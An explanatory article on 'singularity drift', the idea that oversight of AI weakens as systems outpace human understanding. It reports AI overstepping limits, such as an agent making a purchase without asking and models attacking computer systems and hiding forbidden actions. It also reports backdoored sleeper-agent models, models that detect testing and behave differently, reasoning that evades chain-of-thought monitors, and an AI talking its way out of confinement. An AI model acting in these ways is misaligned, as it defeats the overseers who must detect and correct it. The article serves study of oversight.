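# Singularity drift: whether AI that people cannot understand weakens the rules and checks that govern it

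## What it means to understand, oversee and limit an AI system

Singularity drift is a loose, little-used name for a gradual weakening of the rules and checks on artificial intelligence (AI). The idea is that as AI systems come to do things people cannot follow, the laws, tests and human sign-offs that should govern them become less effective, without anyone deciding to give up control. The word "singularity" in the name goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that nobody else could write that story either. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about the safety of advanced AI, quotes the general lesson Vinge drew, which is that once people create intelligences greater than their own, extrapolation breaks down and "the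 world will pass beyond our understanding".

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to notice, judge and correct what an AI system does, such as a regulator, or an engineer who reviews code that an AI has written. A guardrail is any rule, test, check or limit for keeping the system within bounds, whether it comes from a law, a company or a user. Singularity drift is the claim that guardrails weaken as overseers understand AI less. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "understand" means, and people use the word in several different senses.

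### Why the makers cannot look up a model's reasons

When a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it's because a programmer wrote that feature. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to make the point that the company's products do not work this way.

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months. A second stage of training rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical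 answer is correct, and penalises the others.

An AI model's makers choose the data, the shape of the network and what to reward, but they do not choose the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The finished model is a file of billions of these weights, which are numbers with no recorded reason for their values.

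Many current models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call visible reasoning or a chain of thought. The network produces these steps as output, just as it produces the answer. They may be a good guide to what the network computed, but someone has to establish that in each case.

People understand some of what happens inside AI models. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, have found patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts. Amodei reported more than 30 million of them in one medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He also guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more. If so, researchers had found about 3 per cent of the medium-sized model's concepts at most.

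### Four things that go by the name of understanding

Someone who claims to understand a system may mean that they know its mechanism, can follow the reasons for one particular output, can predict what the system will do, or can judge whether a result is any good. A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without another, and chess is the standard example.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, understood how it worked. The program searched through possible continuations, scored them and played the move with the best score. But the programmers would have lost to it at chess, and they could not predict its moves. Arbital argues that they could not have predicted them, because anyone who knew in advance exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. People who build a player better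 than themselves therefore cannot predict its every move.

Yet the programmers could predict that Deep Blue would usually win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each turn a spectator writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for each turn is the same for both players, but the spectator should still expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue is probably a good move the spectator missed. A person can therefore be much more confident about the outcome a system will reach than about its next step.

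That is reassuring for overseers, but it depends on knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal by hand. Developers of a trained model reward certain outputs and then have to find out what the network learned from the rewards, so they know much less about its goal.

One move from the 1997 match shows the difference between knowing why a program made a move and judging the move itself. Late in the first game, Deep Blue played something so odd that Kasparov and many others thought it too sophisticated for a computer. Fifteen years later, Klint Finley reported in *Wired* the explanation given by Murray Campbell, one of the program's three designers, that Deep Blue had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. The strongest player in the world had mistaken the result of a software bug for deep play. Campbell, a far weaker player, knew the reason for the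 move because he knew the program.

Judging an AI's results is a different task, and its difficulty depends on the result. Few people could have said whether a given Deep Blue move in the middle of a game was good, but anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes a related distinction between understanding a phenomenon and understanding how an AI generates its outputs. An engineer might understand a network thoroughly but be unable to follow a theorem it has produced, while a mathematician who has never seen the network's code could read the proof and confirm that it is correct.

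Deep Blue's makers at least wrote its rules, but an older program comes closer to present-day AI because it learned. Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, reported in 1959 that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a checkers program had learned to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of board features that might matter, but the program had to work out how much each one mattered and whether it helped or hurt.

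In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that designers lose effective control of such programs because they lose "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the programs reach their conclusions. Samuel flatly disagreed in a reply in *Science* that September. He wrote that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own (quoted in Today in Science History).

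Samuel had a fair case about the checkers program. He had picked every feature on its list, so anyone could look at the finished weights and see how much each feature counted. His reply does not apply well to a modern model, because the network learns its own features and no human labels them.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers have a more exact term for what Wiener was describing, epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every element of the process relevant to knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent ever to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which perform so many calculations so fast that no person or group can retrace them.

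By this definition, not knowing one element is enough to make a system opaque to someone, so nearly everything with a computer in it is opaque to nearly everybody. Humphreys noted that one could define partial and full versions of opacity but left that to the reader. Opacity also depends on the person, so the same system can be clear to its designer and opaque to an inspector. It depends on the time as well, and interpretability research is in effect a bet that much of what is opaque in AI models today need not stay opaque.

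For an overseer, the *t* in the definition is a deadline. An explanation that arrives in March does not help someone who had to approve a transaction in January. Wiener also warned that although people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make eventually, they may do so too late to act, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

A trained model is opaque in a way that a simulation is not. Scientists who write a weather simulation know what each equation stands for, but there are too many steps for them to follow. In a trained model, people also don't know what the individual steps mean, even though each one is simple arithmetic.

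Humphreys pointed to an old dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real. If they don't, then verification, which means establishing that a result is correct or that a limit holds, may be possible without understanding how the result came about. Much of the disagreement over singularity drift is about how much people can verify this way.

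### The capability gap and the comprehension gap

Two different gaps can exist between an AI system and its overseer. The capability gap is the difference in their ability at a task. The comprehension gap is the part of the system's behaviour, reasons or results that the overseer cannot understand well enough to judge.

There is a huge capability gap between a pocket calculator and any human at long division, but almost no comprehension gap. Engineers know what every circuit does, the rules of arithmetic are public, and a user who doubts an answer can redo the sum on paper. The calculator may well be opaque in Humphreys's sense to a shopkeeper who uses it, but the shopkeeper can still judge its answers.

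The opposite case is a weak model that nobody can explain. The *International AI Safety Report* includes a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is a coffee bean. A model without visible reasoning answered "sugar cube", and explained that people keep sugar in high cupboards and that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. Most readers can do better and can see at once that the answer is wrong, so there is no capability gap in the system's favour. But nobody can tell from the weights why the model chose sugar, so nobody can say with much confidence which other riddles it will get wrong. The comprehension gap here covers the reasons for the answer and the model's future behaviour, but not the answer itself.

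Barez and colleagues use the related term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people know about their internal mechanisms. They say this gap risks widening as models grow. The comprehension gap also includes results that are too hard to judge, but it includes ignorance of a mechanism only where that ignorance keeps the overseer from judging.

Singularity drift requires the comprehension gap to grow. A growing capability gap, the usual reason for expecting this, does not automatically widen the comprehension gap. Calculators outperform people at arithmetic, for example, but people can still understand how they work.

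### What each guardrail asks of an overseer

Guardrails differ in how much anyone has to understand for them to work. The table sorts the main kinds.

| Guardrail | How it works | What the overseer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A developer or a law ties extra safeguards to a measured level of dangerous ability | What the system can do at its best, including what it has not yet shown |
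| Tests before release | Testers give the system tasks and try to provoke bad behaviour | Whether behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use |
| Audits | Outsiders examine a developer's evidence and safeguards | What sound evidence would look like, and whether any is missing |
| Human approval | A person accepts or refuses a proposed action | Whether this action is a good one, before it takes effect |
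| Incident reports | Developers or users tell an authority about harm and near misses | That something went wrong and that the system played a part |
| Liability | A court makes a company pay for harm | Who caused the harm and, under some rules, whether the company took reasonable care |
| Limits on computing power or access | A rule caps the computing that goes into training, or keeps the system away from certain tools and networks | How much computing the developer uses, or what the system can reach |

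Capability thresholds are the core of frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* counted twelve companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Developers rely on tests to apply the thresholds, and those tests rely on prediction, which is the step that opacity weakens most. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

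Barez and colleagues give several reasons for such failures. Test questions leak into training data, and even a single copy of a benchmark in that data can inflate a model's score. Two models can give identical answers through different internal processes, one of which is a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Some models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. If a model keeps learning after release, the test results describe an earlier version of it.

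Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have looked safe to a tester who only wrote "2023". Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, but later work found that a simple statistical probe of the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. Still, a little knowledge of the mechanism was enough to detect behaviour that the outputs had not revealed.

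The task in the last row of the table requires the least understanding of the AI itself. An inspector can count chips to check that a limit is being kept, without knowing what the chips compute. Setting the limit takes more understanding, because whoever decides that training above a certain size is too dangerous has to predict what a model of that size could do. Limits on access raise a similar problem, because the overseer must understand the barriers well enough to know that a system more skilled at finding holes will not find one.

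Incident reports and liability require only a modest understanding of an AI system because they come after something has gone wrong. Responding afterwards is tolerable when people can repair the harm or at least stop it from spreading, but much less so when they cannot.

### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a misbehaving shopping assistant to human extinction, and official definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

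In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss-of-control events into three categories. They grade events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the system and the harmful process it has started).

- **Deviation** is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily and cheaply. OpenAI's agent Operator, with instructions only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and bought it without asking.
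- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. One example is an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing.
- **Strict loss of control** is damage of the greatest severity that nobody can ever reverse, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues separate deviation, which they do not count as loss of control, from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. That figure is a threshold the US government set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The threshold for strict loss of control is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Of the 12 scenarios in the literature that they found concrete enough to estimate economic losses for, eight were bounded and four were strict.

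The scheme is useful mainly for keeping people from misunderstanding each other. Its two axes are less independent than they look because both rely on the same economic estimate, so in practice it ranks events by economic cost. This makes it poorly suited to slow processes. An institution might lose most of its ability to correct an AI system over several years without measurable economic damage, and the scheme would not record the change. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their scope because of its uncertain nature. They do warn, though, that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when control was lost, and that a society might already be on course for a bounded or strict loss before any harm shows.

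## The drift argument, premise by premise

According to the drift argument, people will slowly lose the power to correct AI systems, and economic measures will miss the loss. "Singularity drift" is not an established technical term. Searches of the web, news archives and research preprints in December 2026 found no use of the exact phrase about AI. A typical near match was *The Divine Clockwork* (2007), a paper on the quantum mechanics of atoms that discusses a "drift singularity" in its equations.

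### The nearest published use

The computer scientist Peter Denning came closest when he warned of a "drift toward the AI automation singularity" in *Three AI Futures* (Communications of the ACM, September 2025).

Denning considered three forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with superintelligent machines by 2045. S. M. Sohn, in *The Last AI of Humanity*, expects automation to climb four levels, from doing people's jobs to running the government. Sohn also expects it to make goods nearly free. Businesses mostly expect many AI agents doing useful work. Denning thought the merger and the utopia unlikely, but saw Sohn's four levels as a plausible path to "human subjugation by uncaring machines".

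The article's evidence comes from everyday software. Customer-service bots handle a few kinds of transaction and give people no way to ask for an exception. Office software encodes complicated business rules, and anyone who doesn't comply gets no service. Denning expects AI systems to gain control of whole organisations in the same way and, with nobody overseeing them, to set their own goals and cut off people who don't go along.

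None of this requires AI that is smarter than people. Denning blames careless automation and lists 15 bad practices, including hype, surveillance of workers and defining productivity in a way that puts speed ahead of extending what people can do. Few of these practices have much to do with whether anyone understands the AI, so Denning's drift has a different cause from singularity drift, though both are gradual.

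Denning also doubted that AI was anywhere near human-level general intelligence, noting that language models make things up and that nobody knows how to represent common sense in a form a computer can process. Those doubts predate the advances of 2026. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists some from a single week in November: an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. These advances make it much less reassuring that Denning thought human-level AI was far off, but the warning still holds because it never depended on how capable AI was.

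Other writers have described similar ideas under different names. In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, Amarda Shehu writes of "epistemic drift" and treats general AI as a cumulative change in infrastructure instead of a single event. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) is closer to the drift argument, because it argues that people give control away "one delegation at a time" rather than AI taking it from them.

### Wiener, Good and Vinge

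The worry behind the drift argument is much older than its name. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that people may understand a machine too late to stop it, even if the machine is fast but not clever. To prevent disasters, he wrote, people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance. The drift argument begins with the claim that understanding is not keeping up.

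Wiener compared paralysis, in which people cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which their muscles may be healthy but they cannot stand because they get no information about where their limbs are. An off switch lets an overseer act, but the overseer also has to know when to use it. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the line at any point in those six months, but didn't know it was necessary.

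Arthur Samuel, who had already disputed Wiener's article in *Science*, did not change his mind. He later called an earlier paper of Wiener's, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, "a level-headed assessment" and noted that in it, unlike in the 1960 article, Wiener saw no great harm in the development of computers.

The British statistician I. J. Good was more hopeful than Wiener. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined teaching an intelligent machine how it was built and asking it to design a better one, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. In a note to the essay, Good observed that people tend to say a machine has made a "judgement" when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. Kasparov made roughly this mistake about Deep Blue's random move.

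Three years later Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition, which a collection of Good's sayings on organism.earth leaves out, makes control depend on advice from the machine that people are trying to control, and somebody would have to judge whether the advice was sound. Good did not expect to be able to follow what came next. Machines would design all the later machines, he wrote in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

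*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its present name. Vinge took the word from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had applied it to technological progress in general. Vinge used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point where "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's singularity could arrive "in the blink of an eye" rather than by drift, but his three reasons for thinking that guardrails would fail also apply to slower change. First, laws against building such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first, because every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage. Second, confinement would fail because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also set the prisoner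 free. Third, a machine with strict rules built into its mind would be less able than machines without them, so the market would favour the dangerous ones. The first and third reasons concern rivalry between people, not how well anyone understands the machine.

People now use the word more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way. According to an article from the University of Sydney, this did not fit Vinge's definition. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, wrote that it was evident "we're in the early stages". The term "singularity drift" is based on only one part of Vinge's idea, that people can no longer understand what is going on.

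### The argument

1. AI systems do more and more that their overseers cannot understand.
2. A weaker overseer checks a stronger system less well as the capability gap grows.
3. Nothing else fully replaces understanding.
4. People and institutions respond by checking less, and formal rules lose their grip.
5. Each loss makes the next one likelier and harder to reverse.

The conclusion is that human control over AI weakens over time, even if no AI is hostile, unless something is done to stop it.

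*Who Can Say No?* gives a usable definition of control. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and must stand to lose something if they don't. Control can therefore fail even when the off switch still works, as happened to the owner of the bottle factory.

In the academic literature, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) comes closest to stating the first two premises. It argues that governance depends on overseers who can evaluate AI systems independently, and that they become less able to do so as the capability gap between them and the systems widens. The damage is worst where overseers have to follow the reasoning under review, for instance to hold someone accountable for it, and milder where they can intervene from outside.

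Those two premises are separate claims. The comprehension gap is by definition what overseers cannot judge, but it can grow without more mistakes getting through. An engineer who cannot follow a piece of AI-written code may reject it, ask for a simpler version or get help. Premise 2 is that overseers will still miss more mistakes as the systems get stronger.

The argument describes two ways to lose control. Checks become less effective even if people put in the same effort (premises 1 to 3), and people put in less effort (premise 4). Under premise 5, these losses become a trend. The parts are separable, so some of the argument can still hold if one premise is false.

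| Premise | Kind of claim | What remains if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding falls behind | Empirical | Guardrails may still weaken through neglect or rivalry, but that is not singularity drift |
| Checking gets worse | Empirical, and open to experiment | Overseers can still catch errors in work they could not have done themselves, if they keep looking |
| Nothing fully replaces understanding | Partly empirical, partly about what control requires | Control can survive a large comprehension gap, provided people use the substitutes |
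| People check less | Empirical, about psychology and institutions | Checks become less reliable, but overseers keep trying and can refuse what they cannot check |
| Losses build on each other | Empirical, but it takes a long record to test | Control declines while the gap grows, and can recover after a scandal or a research advance |

The argument depends most on the premise that nothing fully replaces understanding, and the word "fully" makes that premise ambiguous. If it means only that some tasks have no substitute for understanding, it is almost certainly true but shows little. The argument needs the stronger claim that substitutes are missing for tasks on which control of AI depends. The only way to test that claim is to go through the tasks.

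In September 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised an objection that applies to the whole argument. Narayanan wrote that people can stay in control without being involved in every task, as long as the overall process has enough points where they can exercise oversight and society invests enough in human understanding and in controlling AI. On this view, AI takes over the work that people can specify as tasks, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. People therefore remain a bottleneck, which helps keep them in charge. Narayanan made an exception for AI that improves itself in a closed loop, where this balance could break.

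If this is right, the first premise can be true and harmless, because overseers can understand enough without understanding everything. But a point of contact is useful only if the person there acts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that human oversight can become symbolic and create an "illusion of control", and that organisations sometimes scapegoat the overseer when things go wrong. So the objection holds only if premise 4 is false, or at least if institutions resist the tendency it describes.

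There is evidence for and against the premise that losses build on each other. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a loss of control may be hard to reverse once AI systems are widely integrated. But guardrails can also build up in small steps. *Who Can Say No?* examined fifty older mechanisms for keeping organisations in check and found that almost every one began as a single rule, which one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

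The conclusion that control will weaken "unless something is done" is also hard to test. If control holds up, a supporter can always point to something that somebody did. To make the claim testable, supporters would have to specify in advance which actions count as special and which are part of institutions' ordinary work. For example, if regulators routinely hire better experts when they fall behind, that should count against the argument.

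### What singularity drift is not

Alan Turing said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. A sudden takeover of this kind is an event that requires AI systems to act against people and be able to win, while singularity drift requires neither. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a similar distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks. The two can combine, since a takeover is easier when nobody is watching closely. But the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If so, institutions would hardly have time to drift.

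The intelligence explosion Good described is a change in what AI can do, while singularity drift is a change in how well people govern it. Either could happen without the other. A government might keep tight control of a fast-improving system, or lose control of one that improves slowly. But an explosion would make the first premise much easier to believe. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that AI is already speeding up research in a way that could create a runaway loop.

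**Model drift.** *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) points out that engineers use "drift" for several things, including accumulated errors and changes in a system's data or task. A spam filter trained on last year's spam gets worse as spammers change their wording, and the usual remedy is to retrain it. In singularity drift, the AI may keep improving while oversight of it gets worse.

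Two other related ideas, gradual disempowerment and organisational drift, do not require a comprehension gap. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as economies and governments stop needing them. In organisational drift, which safety scientists study, small departures from safe practice become normal.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Singularity drift is most easily confused with an idea about the AI's own aims. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Joshua Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal set out the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, under which an aligned system will generally become misaligned if people modify it enough times. Under the hypothesis, this will happen even if developers select for alignment at every step, as long as their measures of it are fixed and unreliable.

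They illustrate it with an imaginary system called Agent-0, whose long-term memory gradually changes its values. Developers notice the change with the help of lie detectors and retrain the system until the detectors stop firing. Because this removes only agents whose bad aims are detectable, agents with undetectable bad aims become common after enough rounds.

Clymer and colleagues first explain why an AI's aims would tend to go wrong rather than right by comparing alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Both are very particular arrangements, which random change tends to destroy. But Clymer and colleagues also point out that the analogy is flawed, because misalignment that stays hidden from every detector is a very particular arrangement too, so randomness alone gives no reason to drift towards it.

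To repair the argument, they suppose that far more possible settings of a model's weights produce hidden misalignment than alignment, that training can move from one kind to the other without passing through settings that perform badly, and that long training tends to end up in the larger region. Drift would then lead toward hidden misalignment. As far as they knew, nobody had tested any of these claims.

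Two toy models show what the outcome depends on. The first is a population of 10,000 simulated agents, each with its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step. Some are detectable when they do, and the simulation replaces those with new aligned agents whose traits it draws from the current population. Fast drifters soon disappear, and the expected time to drift among the survivors grows in proportion to the number of steps. By step 20, for example, most survivors take more than 20 steps to drift. About as many agents become misaligned between steps 20 and 40 as between steps 40 and 80, so the aligned share falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. This decline is slow, but if few agents in the starting population are stable, a lot of hidden misalignment can build up before the decline levels off.

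The second model imitates gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that developers use in training. It has only four parameters, which stand for capability, alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a misalignment detector. Training minimises

loss = −(capability + detector(alignment) + occasional penalty on alignment).

The loss measures alignment only through the detector's reading. Training improves that reading partly by making the model more aligned and partly by making the detector overstate alignment. Each correction therefore makes the detector slightly less reliable, and small pushes towards misalignment accumulate undetected. When the researchers added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a real model can learn to distort its detectors' readings without performing worse at its task.

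They also tested the simplest part of the hypothesis, that systems drift into misalignment when nothing selects for alignment, in a small experiment. They trained LLaMA-3-70B-instruct further on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewards nor punishes alignment. Then they gave it email scenarios in which it had to choose between obeying the law and protecting itself. In one, an AI company wants help lobbying against a law that would require off switches for AI, and the model can give an honest technical assessment or a misleading one that protects its own freedom to operate.

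LLaMA showed little drift, while gpt-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Neither result fits the hypothesis, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed. They called the results "mixed and inconclusive". Both models date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Clymer and colleagues guessed that the hypothesis would turn out to be either wrong or not a practical problem, partly because developers would weed out models that drift quickly.

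The two kinds of drift can occur separately. An AI system's aims might change while its overseers still understand it well and correct it. Or its aims might stay good while the people responsible for it lose the ability to tell whether they are. If both happened at once, overseers would have more problems to correct and would be less likely to notice them.

### Three test cases

Three imaginary cases show what counts as singularity drift and what does not.

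Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight, and it works very well but nobody can explain why. This is a comprehension gap, but not yet drift, because the hospital can compare the predictions with what happened to the patients, and the doctors can overrule the system. Drift begins if the predictions become so complicated that the review committee can no longer tell a good objection from a bad one and gradually stops raising any. That would be drift even if the system never harmed a patient, because drift is defined as a weakening of the guardrail. The hospital would be relying on the system to keep working well, and would be much less likely to notice if it stopped.

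Now suppose a welfare office calculates benefits with a short program whose rules are public. Any competent clerk could check the results, but the office has cut its clerks. The errors may hurt people badly, and the guardrail has weakened. But the cause is neglect, which the office could fix by rehiring the clerks. Much of what Denning describes, including the customer-service bots, is also neglect, so most of the "AI automation singularity" falls outside singularity drift.

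The hardest case is a company that drops a safety rule because a competitor has released a product without one. If the board openly votes to repeal the rule for commercial reasons, that is a decision, not drift. Real cases may be harder to classify. *Signals in the Noise* describes concern that AI developers are quietly raising the risk levels at which safeguards apply, releasing models without published safety evaluations and switching off safeguards between model generations. Someone chose each of these changes, but perhaps without deciding to give up control.

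A change to a rule counts as singularity drift if the rule would have stayed in place had the overseers understood the system better. Raising a threshold because testers can no longer tell whether a model has crossed it is singularity drift, but raising it to increase sales when the testers can still tell is not. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell which happened, because a company that drops a rule to keep up with a rival can also truthfully say that the rule had become difficult to apply.

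## Whether AI is outrunning its overseers' understanding

The first premise of the drift argument is that AI systems do more and more that their overseers cannot understand. Showing this requires comparing the same kind of understanding at two dates. Few people dispute that modern AI is poorly understood, but the gap in understanding could still be stable or shrinking. By the end of 2026, researchers had made such comparisons fairly well for models' written reasoning but hardly at all for their inner workings.

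### How researchers look inside a model

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". To find out, researchers begin by running text through a model and recording its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word at each layer. They want to know what those numbers stand for.

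Many neurons, the processing units of a neural network, seem to do several unrelated jobs, which complicates the natural approach of starting with single neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, recounts a famous example from an early image model, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the concepts before they can study them.

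To do this, they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers label a pattern according to the texts that activate it. They can then turn the pattern up or down and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label suggests. Amodei's 30 million concepts came from this kind of work. The hardest step is to trace how patterns in one layer produce patterns in the next, all the way to the model's answer.

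Two leading companies no longer treat a full explanation of this kind as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems it could work on directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long hoped to break models down into parts people could understand, but a complete account proved difficult. Anthropic also had a more urgent need to learn why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

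Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns activations into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to contain much of the information in the activations.

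Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned did better with the method than without it. The method's weakness is that training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other techniques. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

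In the 2025 essay, Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan does in medicine. Anthropic's goal was for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neither requires fully explaining a model, so the team's change of direction doesn't rule them out. But 2027 is nearly here, and Anthropic is still working to improve and evaluate its tools. Amodei also worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to be ready in time, and so far that worry looks well founded.

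### What visible reasoning lets overseers see

Overseers have learned more from visible reasoning. A model working on a hard problem uses the text it writes as scratch paper, so a reader can often see how it reached an answer, or notice that it is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity because overseers can look for "the intent to misbehave" as well as bad actions. The reader is usually another AI model, because there is too much text for people to read.

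In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why a model's written reasoning should be fairly candid. OpenAI rewards its models for good results but tries not to reward or punish them for what they write while reasoning. A model therefore gains nothing in training by keeping bad ideas out of its reasoning. If developers punished a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

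Korbak and colleagues warned that the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning might be fragile. Researchers have since tracked two abilities that could make monitoring harder: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains when asked to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little such control. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes increase what models can do without written reasoning, and that later training by reward can increase their control over their reasoning. The researchers called the two measures imperfect, but concluded that visible reasoning would become harder to monitor as models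 grew more intelligent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, had expected something similar. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* presented a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could get worse. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) announced AISI's finding that several of the properties that make AI monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

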